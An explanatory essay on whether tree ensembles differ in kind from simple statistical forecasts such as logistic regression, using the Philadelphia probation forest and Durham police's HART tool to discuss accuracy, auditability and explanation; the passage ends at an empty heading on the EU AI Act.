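# Whether tree ensembles differ in kind from simple statistical forecasts, and how they can be audited

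## How a simple forecast and a tree ensemble each reach a prediction

A statistical forecast uses records of past cases to estimate how a new case will turn out. Probation departments use such forecasts to decide how closely to supervise someone, lenders to decide on loans, and welfare agencies to choose which claims to investigate. A simple forecast weighs a few inputs, such as age and number of past arrests, in a short formula whose form people chose in advance. The formula fits on one line, and anyone with a calculator can check it. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree is a branching sequence of yes/no tests, and a large ensemble contains millions of tests. Some builders and critics of tree ensembles consider them a different kind of forecast from the formula. Whether they are right affects how an outsider can audit an ensemble and what reasons an official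 can give to the person it scores.

Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, describe a tree ensemble in daily use. Philadelphia's probation department began using their models in 2009 to sort each new case into one of three groups: high risk (a forecast of at least one serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual crime, within two years), moderate risk (lesser offences only) and low risk (no new offence).

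### Learning from past records

Builders fit both formulas and tree ensembles to past cases with known outcomes, called the training data. A fitting procedure adjusts the model until its outputs agree well with those outcomes. This is usually called supervised learning (Yazdani, 2025, *Ensemble Learning in Investment*). For the latest Philadelphia model, the training data were 119,988 probation cases that began between 2002 and 2007. Each case had to be at least two years old so that the builders could know what the person had done in the two-year window.

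A model that closely fits its training data may still predict new cases poorly, because records contain accidents as well as patterns, and a flexible enough model will reproduce both. If the only three 41-year-olds with two arrests in the file happened to reoffend, the model may treat every later 41-year-old with two arrests as a likely reoffender. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, explains that past a certain point, a closer fit to the training data usually stops reducing the error in the wider population and often starts to increase it. Statisticians call this overfitting. To detect it, the builder needs test data, which are records not used to fit the model. Barnes and Hyatt compared their three successive models on cases from 2001, a year they had left out of all the training samples.

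### The formula

Logistic regression is the standard formula for a yes/no outcome. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the textbook chapter *Supervised Learning Methods* writes it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂

Here p is the probability of the outcome and p / (1 − p) is the odds, so the left-hand side is the log-odds. People choose the inputs and the shape of the formula. A fitting procedure then uses the data to set the weights (the β's), usually to the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

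Take an invented formula for rearrest within two years:

log-odds = −1.5 + 0.4 × prior arrests − 0.03 × (age − 30)

For a 22-year-old with 3 prior arrests, the sum is −1.5 + 1.2 + 0.24 = −0.06. Converting this back to a probability gives p = 1 / (1 + e^0.06), or about 0.485. If the department sets its threshold at one half, this person falls just below it.

A fourth arrest would add another 0.4 to the log-odds and raise the 22-year-old's probability to 0.584. Each additional unit of an input multiplies the odds by e^β, as the course notes *Classification* explain. For arrests, this multiplier is about 1.49 for everyone, but the resulting change in probability varies from person to person. A first arrest raises a 30-year-old's probability by about 7 points, from 0.182 to 0.250, while the fourth arrest raises the 22-year-old's by about 10 points.

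### A single decision tree

A program chooses the tests in a decision tree by trying every available way of splitting the training records in two and keeping the split that best separates the outcomes. It then repeats the search within each group.

Suppose 40 of 100 records show a rearrest. A split at age 25 gives 40 younger people with 24 rearrests (60%) and 60 older people with 16 (27%). A split at three prior arrests gives 30 people with 21 rearrests (70%) and 70 people with 19 (27%). One common score, which Friedman uses, multiplies the squared difference between the two rates by n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. The arrest split scores higher than the age split (3.86 against 2.67), so the program splits on arrests. It then repeats the process on each group separately, stopping when everyone in a group has the same outcome or when no further split helps. Each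 final group is called a leaf, and the program forecasts the leaf's most common outcome for anyone who lands there.

Real trees go much deeper. Barnes and Hyatt trace one path through tree number 404 of the latest Philadelphia model. The first test is whether the person's first violent offence as an adult came before the age of 25.95. The path follows those who were older or had no such offence, then keeps those whose first adult offence of any kind came before 28.8, which leaves 37.8% of all cases. Tests on age at first juvenile offence, current age and years since the last serious offence narrow the group to 253 cases. Tests further down use home zip code and days spent in jail. After 12 tests the path ends in two leaves with three past cases each. The leaf for people under 19.43 forecasts moderate risk, and the leaf for those above that age forecasts high risk.

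The whole tree has 17,509 nodes, a count that appears to include the leaves. Every test has two exits, so there is one more leaf than there are tests, and the tree would have 8,754 tests. The full model has 500 trees and 8.74 million nodes. Barnes and Hyatt also call these nodes "decision points", but by the same calculation only about 4.4 million of them would be tests.

### Three trees and a vote

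Here are three small invented trees, with the forecast each gives for the 22-year-old with 3 prior arrests.

| Tree | First test | If yes | If no | Forecast for the 22-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 or more prior arrests? | Under 25: rearrest. 25 or over: no rearrest | No rearrest | Rearrest |
| B | Under 21? | Rearrest | 5 or more prior arrests: rearrest. Fewer: no rearrest | No rearrest |
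| C | 3 or more prior arrests? | Rearrest | Under 19: rearrest. 19 or over: no rearrest | Rearrest |

Each tree's output counts as one vote, and the ensemble forecasts rearrest by two votes to one. The formula put the same person's probability of rearrest slightly below one half. Both models are made up, so their disagreement isn't evidence for either, but it shows how the choice of model can change the category of a borderline case.

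Tree A also contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input on the forecast depends on the value of another. Tree A gives a 22-year-old and a 40-year-old the same forecast if each has one prior arrest, but opposite forecasts if each has three. In the formula, ten more years of age subtract 0.3 from the log-odds however many arrests there are. A modeller who wanted an interaction there would have to add a term for it, such as age multiplied by arrests. In a tree, an interaction comes from placing one test beneath another. Friedman notes that a tree with J leaves can produce interactions among at most J − 1 inputs.

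Barnes and Hyatt consider this a practical advantage. In an earlier version of their model, removing the number of past warrants for absconding from probation as an input would have reduced accuracy by less than 2%. They conjecture that the input might still matter for a few people, such as young offenders with a drug history and three or more earlier spells on probation.

### Random forests

Single trees are easy to read, but they are typically less accurate than the best alternatives, according to the course slides *Tree-based Methods*. Much of this inaccuracy comes from instability. In the example with 100 records, the age split could have come before the arrest split if a few of the cases had been different, and every later test would then have applied to different people.

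Breiman (1996) made use of this weakness in *Bagging Predictors*. His procedure draws a random sample from the training records with replacement, so some records appear several times and others not at all. It grows a tree on that sample, repeats the process many times, then averages the trees' numerical outputs or counts their votes.

Averaging helps because errors that differ from tree to tree partly cancel. Suppose a person's true probability of rearrest is 0.6 and three trees give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Their squared errors are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.09, or 0.063 on average. The mean of the three forecasts is 0.567, with a squared error of 0.001. The difference between 0.063 and 0.001 is exactly the variance of the three forecasts, so averaging reduces the error more when the trees disagree more. It does not reduce an error that all the trees share. Breiman proved the general result for numerical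 forecasts on the assumption that each tree gets a fresh training set from the population. Resampling a single set only imitates this, and he found that it can slightly reduce the accuracy of stable methods. He counts linear regression on all the inputs as fairly stable, so averaging would do little to improve a fixed formula.

Voting carries more risk. If a group of people has a 90% rearrest rate and 60% of the trees forecast rearrest for them, a tree picked at random is right 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), whereas the majority vote is right 90% of the time. But if only 40% of the trees forecast rearrest, the majority vote is right only 10% of the time, which is worse than a single tree. In practice, voting usually reduces errors. Across the eleven classification data sets Breiman tried, 50 trees together made between 6% and 77% fewer errors than one.

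There is a limit to this, because trees from overlapping samples resemble one another. If each tree's forecast has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of m trees has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / m

Yazdani uses this expression to explain the design of random forests. Adding trees shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. The average of 500 trees still has about half the variance of one tree if the correlation is 0.5, and about a tenth if it is 0.1.

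In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) therefore added a second source of randomness. At every split, the program draws a small random group of inputs and looks for the best split only among those. In Philadelphia it draws three of the twelve inputs, so any given input, however strong, is left out of three-quarters of the draws. Each of the 500 trees then counts as one vote, and the software resolves a tie in favour of the highest risk category.

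Restricting the choice makes the trees less alike but also makes each one weaker. Breiman expressed this trade-off as an upper limit on the forest's error rate, ρ̄(1 − s²) / s², where ρ̄ is the average correlation between trees and s is their strength. For a yes/no outcome, strength is the average share of trees that are right minus the share that are wrong. If trees are right 80% of the time, s is 0.6, and a correlation of 0.1 limits the error to 18%. A correlation of 0.2 raises the limit to 36%, well above the 20% error of a single tree. The formula can therefore guide the design of a forest but estimates its performance poorly, and Breiman thought the limit was likely to be loose.

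His experiments also exaggerate the forest's advantage over a single tree, because they compare the forest with its own trees, which are restricted in a way that makes them weaker than a tree built to stand alone. On 1,000 German credit records, the forest misclassified 24.4% of cases and its individual trees 33.3%. On a set of diabetes records, the forest misclassified 24.2% and its individual trees 33.1%, but a single tree built to stand alone had misclassified only 25.3% of the same records in the 1996 experiments.

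Random sampling also provides a built-in test, called the out-of-bag estimate. Each sample leaves out about a third of the records, so the program can score every record using only the trees trained without it. On this test, the latest Philadelphia model put 79,299 of 119,935 cases (66%) in the right category. That figure may be slightly too high, because more than a third of the offenders had several cases in the file, and a tree trained without one of a person's cases may have trained on another.

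Adding trees does not cause a forest to overfit; Breiman proved that its error approaches a limit. Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange (2026), in *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?*, cite work by Probst and Boulesteix showing that the error rate can still rise as the forest grows if single trees get some cases wrong about half the time or more, because majority voting can reinforce those errors.

### Gradient boosting

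Gradient boosting, the method in Friedman's 2001 paper, builds trees one at a time, fitting each to the error left by the earlier trees, and adds up their outputs to make a prediction.

Before building any trees, the program gives everyone in the 100 records the same forecast, the overall rearrest rate of 0.40, or −0.405 in log-odds. The residual (outcome minus forecast) is 0.60 for a person with a rearrest on record and −0.40 for a person without one. The first tree separates these residuals as well as it can. If it splits at three prior arrests, the 22-year-old falls in the group with a 70% rearrest rate, where the average residual is 0.30. Friedman's rule converts this into a step of 1.25 in log-odds (0.30 divided by 0.40 × 0.60). The program takes only a fraction of the step, a tenth in most of his simulations, which moves the 22-year-old's forecast from 0.40 to 0.43. The program then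 fits the second tree to the residuals from the updated forecasts. After the last tree, it adds the starting value and one leaf value from each tree, and converts the total into a probability with the same curve that logistic regression uses.

Small steps need more trees but usually give better forecasts. In one simulation with 5,000 records, full steps did best after 15 trees, with an error 0.48 times that of a constant forecast. Steps of 0.06 took 326 trees and reduced this ratio to 0.32.

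Boosted trees can be small because boosting does not rely on averaging out the individual errors of deep trees. Most of Friedman's trees had 11 leaves, while the Philadelphia tree has thousands. Yazdani says boosting mainly reduces bias, the error a model makes when it is too simple to follow the pattern in the data. Unlike a forest, a boosted model can overfit as trees accumulate, so its builder needs held-back records to decide when to stop adding them.

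The formula used two multiplications and a few additions to produce a forecast for the 22-year-old. By Barnes and Hyatt's account, the Philadelphia software makes thousands of comparisons for every forecast. Does the forest make the same kind of forecast as the formula in many more steps, or a different kind? Some have said it is a different kind in the case of the forest that police in Durham, England, used to sort arrested people by risk.

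## The Durham police model and the claim that its forecasts are of a different kind

After an arrest in England and Wales, a police custody officer decides whether to hold the suspect, grant bail, prosecute or deal with the case out of court. Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, offered some suspects a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint instead of prosecution. According to the Law Gazette, a place on the programme would be wasted on someone who would not have reoffended anyway, and giving one to someone who went on to rape or murder would be a disaster. Custody officers tended to be cautious, so the force commissioned a random forest, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), to help them find suspects between these two extremes. Geoffrey Barnes of the University of Cambridge, co-author of the Philadelphia study, built it with the force.

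The fullest account of the model is Urwin's (2016) master's thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*. Urwin was the force's head of criminal justice and Barnes supervised her thesis, so the people who tested HART had an interest in its success. But she reports its failures in detail.

### How Durham built the forest

The training data were about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. The three classes follow those used in Philadelphia. High risk means a serious offence within two years, moderate risk means only lesser offences in that period, and low risk means no offence.

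HART has 34 inputs. Urwin told the news site UKAuthority in 2017 that 29 of them concern offending. The other five are age, sex, postcode area, a commercial classification of neighbourhoods, and the number of intelligence reports the police hold on the person, regardless of their quality. *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, an article by the campaign group Fair Trials, lists some of the neighbourhood labels, including "Disconnected Youth" and "Asian Heritage".

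Trees and formulas differ in how they handle one of the model's coding rules. For people with no serious offence on record, the builders entered 100 as the number of years since the last one. A tree can separate these people with a single test, such as whether the number is above 90. A formula with one weight for years would treat them as if they had committed a serious offence 100 years ago, unless the modeller added a separate term for them.

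The forest has 509 trees, and with three classes to choose from, the winning class may have less than half of their votes.

The force also decided how much each kind of error should count. It considered the worst mistake to be a low forecast for someone who goes on to commit a serious offence, and it accepted more false alarms to make that mistake rarer. The forest therefore forecast high risk for 16.7% of the construction cases, although only 11.2% had a serious offence. The user of a logistic regression can also weigh errors, by choosing the threshold, although Urwin calls this weighing unique to random forests. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, explain that moving the threshold trades false alarms against missed cases. If a missed rearrest is twice as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag anyone whose probability p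 is above one third, because 2p is then greater than 1 − p. That would include the 22-year-old in the invented formula, whose probability was 0.485.

### How 509 trees voted on nine suspects

To validate HART, Urwin ran all 14,882 custody events from 2013 through the finished forest and compared the forecasts with the force's records for the following two years. She then examined nine suspects closely: three with a low forecast and a serious outcome, three with a high forecast and no new arrest, and three with a high forecast and a serious outcome. She chose two in each group at random and one by hand.

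| Case | Votes for high | Votes for moderate | Votes for low | Forecast | Outcome on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 37 | 454 | Low | Arrest for rape |
| 2 | 115 | 196 | 198 | Low | Arrest for arson and wounding |
| 3 | 114 | 78 | 317 | Low | Arrest for sexual offences against a child |
| 4 | 308 | 165 | 36 | High | No new arrest |
| 5 | 264 | 213 | 32 | High | No new arrest |
| 6 | 248 | 242 | 19 | High | No new arrest |
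| 7 | 228 | 217 | 64 | High | Arrest for robbery |
| 8 | 279 | 217 | 13 | High | Arrest for robbery |
| 9 | 414 | 87 | 8 | High | Arrest for murder |

Case 2 was a 34-year-old man who had not been arrested for nearly ten years. A majority of the trees, 311 of 509, forecast a new offence, but they split between high and moderate risk, so "no new offence" won by two votes. In case 6, the vote would have tied if three trees had voted moderate instead of high. Checkpoint took people at moderate risk and excluded those at high risk, so those three votes could have affected whether a suspect faced prosecution if HART had been in use in 2013. Urwin chose both cases by hand, so they don't show how often the vote is this close. Case 7, which was picked at random, was decided by 11 votes.

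A large majority of the trees can also be wrong. Urwin describes the forecast in case 1 as highly confident, but HART used only Durham's own records, which showed a 32-year-old with no history. The man lived outside the force's area, and two other forces had six entries on him for domestic abuse or drugs.

HART forecasts arrest rather than guilt. Of the six people with a serious outcome, a court convicted the man in case 9 and acquitted the man in case 2. The police took no further action over the serious offence in the other four cases. Case 4 counts as a false alarm, although the man accepted a caution for criminal damage during the two years. He had gone to the police station voluntarily, so the data contained no arrest. Any formula fitted to the same records would have the same problem.

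### The validation results

HART classified 68.5% of the construction cases correctly by the out-of-bag estimate, and 62.8% of the 2013 cases. Calling every suspect moderate, the most common outcome in 2013, would have been right 48.4% of the time. HART improved on that by about 14 points, compared with 20 in the construction data. This comparison slightly understates HART's usefulness, because calling everyone moderate would miss every serious offender, and the police force had accepted some loss of accuracy to catch more of them.

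| 2013 cases, % of all | Actually high | Actually moderate | Actually low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast high | 6.26 | 10.01 | 2.23 | 18.49 |
| Forecast moderate | 4.88 | 32.53 | 13.55 | 50.95 |
| Forecast low | 0.73 | 5.81 | 24.02 | 30.55 |
| Total | 11.86 | 48.35 | 39.79 | 100 |

Accuracy fell most for the people who mattered most to the force, those who proved to be high risk. HART had forecast high risk for 72.6% of them in the construction data, but for only 52.7% in 2013. Of the people it forecast as high risk, 33.8% had a serious offence on record within two years, so about two in three of those forecasts were wrong.

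The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported much better figures, with low forecasts accurate 98% of the time and high forecasts 88%. Urwin's tables show where these numbers come from. Of the people forecast low, 98% had no *serious* offence, but only 78.6% had no offence at all, which is what a low forecast means. Of those forecast high, 88% had some new offence, usually a lesser one. Among all suspects in 2013, 88% had no serious offence and 60% had some new offence, so HART's forecasts did carry information about both outcomes, though less than the headline figures suggest.

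Urwin attributes part of the drop to changing crime, since recorded violence and sexual offences were rising. However, the share of suspects with a serious offence rose only from 11.2% to 11.9%. The construction figure may also have been too high, because people with several arrests weaken the out-of-bag test, as they did in Philadelphia. Urwin reports that the Philadelphia forest lost 8.3 points in its own validation.

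She also writes that the model responded to the new conditions by becoming more cautious. But the trees were the same in both tests, and a person with the same 34 inputs would have received the same 509 votes in 2013 as in 2012. High forecasts rose from 16.7% to 18.5% because the model assessed different people, or because the out-of-bag estimate uses only some of the trees for each case.

### HART against the officers

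In the autumn of 2016, custody officers made their own forecasts for 888 custody events without seeing HART's. They predicted whether the police would arrest the suspect again within two years and whether any of the offences would be serious. Their forecasts matched HART's in 56.2% of cases. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes, 2018) reports 55.5% from a later count. This is less agreement than it seems, because both sets of forecasts were moderate so often that two unrelated sets with the same totals would have matched about 45% of the time. In the sample of 888, HART rated 134 suspects high risk and the officers rated 57, but only 14 suspects were in both groups.

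Barnes later compared the forecasts of both HART and the officers with what happened. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports Barnes's preliminary results for people taken into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. A random guess among three classes would be right only a third of the time, though Fair Trials dismisses HART's figure as no better than flipping a coin. A fairer baseline would be to predict the most common class for everyone, but neither article gives that class's share of these cases. If it was close to the 48% of 2013, HART was about five percentage points more accurate than predicting "moderate" for everyone, and the officers were about four points more accurate.

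Thompson also gives success rates of 89.8% for HART and 81.2% for the officers on people who returned to custody for a serious offence. These figures may be the share of high-risk forecasts that were followed by any new arrest, which is how the BBC's 88% arose. The officers can hardly have rated 81.2% of those who returned as high risk, because they gave that rating to only 6.4% of suspects in the first 888 cases. If about 12% of suspects went on to a serious offence, as in 2013, the officers could have rated little more than half of them high risk, even if every high rating was correct.

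Barnes argued in his preliminary report that HART's other advantage was consistency, because it applied the same rules to every suspect while each officer develops his or her own. This is a good argument for using a statistical forecast, but a points score on paper has the same advantage.

Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, citing the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model to meet ethical and legal requirements. Fair Trials, which obtained the force's figures under freedom of information law, says the police used HART until 2021 and made 22,265 assessments of 12,200 people, though its figures for the three classes add up to 400 more than that total. Thompson wrote in January 2022 that Barnes would publish a full study, with the date yet to be confirmed. None seems to have appeared, so the comparison with the officers still relies on a press account of preliminary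 results.

### What 4.2 million decision points amount to

The claim that HART differs in kind from a simple forecast rests largely on its size. Oswald and colleagues write that the model contains over 4.2 million decision points, each highly dependent on those before it in the tree. They say the force could publish them all, but understanding them would take a huge amount of time and effort. They propose other safeguards instead, including a checklist for police forces called ALGO-CARE.

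Dividing 4.2 million by 509 gives about 8,250 tests per tree. If every tree were perfectly balanced, with all paths equally long, a suspect would go through about 13 tests in each, because 13 yes/no answers can distinguish 8,192 endpoints. One forecast would then use about 6,600 tests, or 0.16% of the total. If the count includes the leaves, as the Philadelphia count appears to, there are only about 2.1 million tests, and a forecast would use about 12 per tree, or 0.3% of them. These figures are illustrative, since real trees are lopsided and some paths are much longer than others. But they are probably not far off, since the path that Barnes and Hyatt traced through a Philadelphia tree of similar size had 12 tests.

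Each decision point depends only on the dozen or so above it on the same path, and not on any in the other 508 trees. The program combines the trees only when it counts their votes. Anyone can therefore write out a suspect's path through one tree as a rule with about 13 conditions. A suspect's overall forecast is harder to follow because it combines 509 such rules, which give conflicting results.

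The total number of decision points also depends on the builder's choices, so it isn't a fixed measure of how complicated the forecasts are. Growing 1,018 trees instead of 509 would double the total to 8.4 million but probably change very few forecasts. The builder also controls how far each tree grows. *What are Classification and Regression Trees and How are They Constructed?* describes a setting, used in forests that predict a number, that stops splitting a group once it is small enough (five records by default). Raising that limit produces smaller trees, with fewer decision points, from the same data.

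A model can be unreadable at a tiny fraction of HART's size. The forum post *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator* considers a boosted model of about a hundred trees, each three tests deep, and concludes that no human could hold it in their head. Such a model has at most about 700 tests. The post attributes the difficulty mainly to interactions. If that is right, HART's millions of decision points make it laborious to read, but a model with far fewer would already be unreadable.

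Barnes also argues from size. He told the University of Cambridge that HART combines its variables in thousands of ways and "our minds simply can't do it". That is true, but few people could add up 34 weighted inputs in their heads either. On paper, the formula takes a few minutes, while HART's 6,600 comparisons would take many hours. But Barnes is comparing a computer with a person, and the question here is about two forecasting methods that both run on a computer.

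### Five claims in one

People who say a forest makes a different kind of forecast may mean any of five things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

The claim may be that HART differs in how it is trained. Scantamburlo and colleagues, who use HART as their main example, write that designers usually choose the inputs and the classes while a learning algorithm generates the decision function. But a fitting procedure also sets the weights in a logistic regression. Tests are needed to establish how much more of the function is learned from the data in a forest, and whether that makes the forest different in kind.

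A second claim concerns the function that the finished model computes, regardless of how the model was built. In *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) contrast HART with OASys, a tool of the UK probation services that relies on simpler regression models. They write that HART's method can handle complex, non-linear relationships but is opaque as a result. Urwin likewise points to plots in which the influence of age on a high-risk forecast follows a curve. A formula can also include a curve if the modeller adds a term for it, so the test is whether a forest computes anything that a formula of manageable length could not. The averages in Urwin's data suggest a simple pattern, but they cannot show whether interactions between variables decided individual cases. Suspects forecast as high risk were 25 years old on average and had 32 earlier offences, while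 those forecast as low risk were 34 and had fewer than one.

Accuracy is a separate question, because two very different functions can give equally good forecasts. Urwin's case for machine learning includes a Philadelphia study in which logistic regression missed almost every future homicide offender. But measuring what the trees add requires comparing a forest with a formula fitted to the same cases, with the same weight given to each type of error. Urwin compared HART's forecasts with the outcomes and with the officers' forecasts, but not with those of a formula. HART's record therefore cannot show whether its forest forecasts better than a formula would, even though HART is the best-documented forest used by police in Britain.

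The statement by Oswald and colleagues about the 4.2 million decision points concerns how hard the forest is to explain. The forest could still be no more accurate than a formula and compute something very similar. The difficulty depends on what someone wants explained. Reading the entire forest would take years, but a suspect may only want to know which facts about him were enough to produce a high forecast, or which facts would have changed it had they been different. A program might answer that without anyone reading the trees, and how much computing this takes is a mathematical question.

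Finally, the difference may lie in the justification that a forecast can support. Urwin concludes that officers can justify a decision made with HART's help because the risk category draws on a vast amount of data. Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that a public decision should also respect principles such as equality before the law, and that people should be able to challenge it. Suppose the man in case 6 had asked why he was rated high risk. Officers could have truthfully told him that 248 trees voted for high and 242 for moderate, but he would have had nothing to dispute. A formula would at least have shown him the weight on each input. If his postcode had a weight, he could have understood the reason and still objected that it was a bad one.

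## What the data decide during training, and where EU law draws a line

The best argument that a tree ensemble differs in kind from a formula is that people write a regression's rule and leave only its numbers to be set in training, whereas a tree-building program writes the rule as well. In the invented rearrest formula, the fitting procedure can change only three numbers. A tree-building program also chooses the tests and their order. Nobody in Philadelphia, for example, decided that 25.95 was an important age. With ten times as many records, the formula would still have three numbers to learn, but a tree grown until every leaf held only a few cases would have about ten times as many tests.

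### Two cultures of modelling

Breiman, who devised random forests, drew a similar distinction between "data modelling" and "algorithmic modelling" in his essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), by Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, summarises it as a difference in how models are built. Data modellers specify the form of the model first and use data to estimate its parameters, while algorithmic modellers derive the logic of the model itself from data. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022), by Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, says that data modellers care mainly about how well a model fits the records used to build it, and algorithmic modellers about how well it predicts new cases.

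Poretschkin's summary puts HART and a logistic regression on opposite sides because people build them differently. The other summary draws the line between groups of researchers, so someone who tests a logistic regression on held-back records is working in the algorithmic culture. Urwin's validation of HART would have worked the same way for a formula. Only Poretschkin's summary supports a difference in kind between the models themselves.

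### Five levels of influence

Poretschkin refines Breiman's distinction into five levels, using a standard description of machine learning. People first choose a hypothesis space, which is the set of functions the program may pick from, and a way to score how far each function's outputs are from the recorded outcomes. Training then picks one function from the set. For the invented formula, the set contains every formula of that shape, with any three numbers in the blanks.

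| Level | What the data determine | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fixed mapping | Nothing, because people wrote the whole rule | Hard-coded rules |
| 1. Parameters | The numbers in a form chosen in advance | Linear and logistic regression |
| 2. Selection | Which of several predefined structures to use | Regression with automatic choice of inputs |
| 3a. Explicit construction | The rules themselves | Decision trees |
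| 3b. Implicit construction | Which cases count as similar, with no rules written out | k-nearest neighbours |
| 4. Representation | The features that the model uses to form its outputs | Deep neural networks |

A points score is at Level 0 if a committee agreed on the points. Stepwise selection is a common Level 2 method. A program starts with no inputs and keeps adding whichever one helps most, until none helps enough. At Level 3b, a k-nearest-neighbours program might find the 20 past suspects most like the new one and forecast whatever most of them went on to do, so it has no rule that anyone could print. A neural network, at Level 4, computes intermediate quantities from its inputs in successive layers, and training determines what those quantities are. For example, a network that classifies photographs receives only pixel values, and its designers do not specify which shapes or textures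 the layers should detect.

Poretschkin does not list tree ensembles, but he assigns a whole system the level of its highest component, which puts a random forest at Level 3a along with a single tree. HART is therefore at a different level from a logistic regression, but at the same level as a small tree that an officer could keep on a card. This means the framework does not support the view that HART is different because it has millions of decision points.

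The boundary between the levels is also gradual. Suppose a program may cut a scale from 0 to 100 at whole numbers. It can place one cut in 99 ways and two cuts in 4,851. Poretschkin would put this program at Level 2, because people could list the options in advance. With many cuts there are too many options to list (ten cuts give about 15.6 trillion), and he treats the result as constructed from the data. Yet he still counts choosing among HART's 34 inputs as selection, even though they have 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, possible subsets, which is more than the 14.9 billion ways of placing seven cuts.

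Neural networks create a bigger difficulty for the original argument. Engineers usually fix the number and size of the layers before training, and training sets only the weights. Described that way, a network belongs at Level 1 with logistic regression, but Poretschkin puts it at Level 4 because its weights define new features. A tree with one test can also be written as a formula, "if input *j* is above *t*, forecast *a*, otherwise forecast *b*", with training filling in *j*, *t*, *a* and *b*. Whether the data determine "the rule" or "the numbers" therefore depends partly on how someone writes the model down.

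The size of the hypothesis space is a more robust difference. One measure of this size is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the functions in the space can divide into two classes in every possible way. It is three for a formula with two weighted inputs and a threshold. For trees, it rises with the number of leaves the builder allows, and it has no maximum if the leaves are unlimited. Poretschkin agrees that a larger space gives a system more capability to infer, and leaves the measure out only because it can be hard to calculate. The measure supports the claim that HART's builders left far more to the data than someone who writes a short formula does, but it is a scale with no obvious point at which a new kind of forecast begins.

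### Are the labels tribal?

Januschowski and colleagues, then at Amazon, reject the usual division of forecasting methods into "statistical" and "machine learning". They consider it "probably of a tribal nature", meaning that it reflects which community uses a method. In work on forecasting series such as weekly sales, they say, some authors use "statistical" for variants of two old families of formulas and "machine learning" for everything else, or just for neural networks and random forests.

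As evidence, they note that the labels "statistical" and "machine learning" don't match the mathematical properties people associate with them. Some exponential smoothing methods, which forecast from a weighted average of past values, count as statistical but are not linear, while linear support vector regression counts as machine learning. The gap in computing time can also be smaller than people expect. On one set of retail data, a widely used statistical program took about 30 milliseconds per forecast, including fitting. A neural network took about 100 milliseconds per forecast, after an hour of training that covered all the series.

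The paper offers nine criteria instead. Four are mathematical: whether a method learns from all series together or from each separately, whether it gives a probability distribution or a single figure, how much computation it needs, and whether it is linear and convex. The paper calls the other five subjective because they concern method or culture. These include whether a method is data-driven or model-driven, whether it is an ensemble or a single model, and whether its purpose is to explain or to predict.

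Unlike building a tree, fitting a logistic regression is a convex problem. Its fitting error, plotted against its weights, forms a single bowl, so any sound program that moves downhill will reach the bottom, and two programs with the same records will normally arrive at the same weights. A tree-building program never revises a split, so it may miss a better tree that starts with a worse split. This mathematical difference is real, but trees share their lack of convexity with neural networks and with some of the models that statisticians use for the volatility of financial prices.

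Januschowski and colleagues argue convincingly against using "machine learning" as if it named a property of a model. Their case does less to weaken the argument from training, since "data-driven vs. model-driven" is one of their own criteria. They classify it as subjective, and so treat it as a difference in approach, but they concede that the line between their two groups of criteria is blurry.

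### Two scorecards from the same records

Banks have long used scorecards, which give an applicant points for facts such as income and past late payments and add them up. The final model is usually a logistic regression, so a scorecard looks like a simple formula. Poretschkin built two scorecards to find out how much of their structure came from data. He used 150,000 public records of borrowers, each labelled with whether the person had fallen more than 90 days behind on a payment, and held back 30% of them for testing. He removed age and number of dependants from both for ethical reasons.

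The builder of a scorecard first cuts each input into ranges, called bins, and gives each bin a "weight of evidence". To calculate it, the builder divides the share of all good borrowers who fall in the bin by the share of all bad borrowers who do, and takes the natural logarithm of the result. In one trial division of monthly income, the lowest bin held 13.1% of the good borrowers and 17.6% of the bad ones, so its weight of evidence was ln(0.131 / 0.176) ≈ −0.30. The regression then sets a weight for each input, and a scaling rule converts the results into points. In these scorecards, every 20 additional points double the odds that the borrower will pay.

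For the semi-automated card, a decision tree chose the cuts for each input. Poretschkin required each resulting bin to hold at least 5% of the cases and risk to move in one expected direction, so that higher income could never lower an applicant's score. A stepwise program then added inputs one at a time until the next would improve its accuracy measure by less than 0.002. For the manual card, people chose the cuts after studying tables of default rates and kept every input that scored above a set level of predictive value.

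Under Poretschkin's scheme, the semi-automated card is at Level 3a because a tree chose its cuts, while the manual card is at Level 1. But the cards are very similar. Both give 8 points to someone with no payments 30 to 59 days late. Someone with two or more loses 28 points on one card and 29 on the other. The clearest difference Poretschkin discusses is in income. The program divided it into eight ranges, at figures such as 3,332.5, while the people divided it into five, at round thousands. For a randomly chosen defaulter and non-defaulter from the test records, the semi-automated card ranks the defaulter as the greater risk 85.2% of the time and the manual card 85.0%.

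Poretschkin points out that an auditor who saw only the final regression would put the semi-automated card at the wrong level, because the tree was used earlier. The comparison also weakens the idea that learned structure makes a model hard to read, since anyone can check either card by hand.

Poretschkin may also overstate the difference between the two workflows. He rates the manual binning as Level 0 because, in his view, human reasoning determined it entirely. But the people who did the binning repeatedly revised their cuts to maximise a statistic computed from the records. This is roughly what the tree-building program does, though they did it by hand and with more common sense, so the data shaped the structure of both cards.

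### The definition in the AI Act

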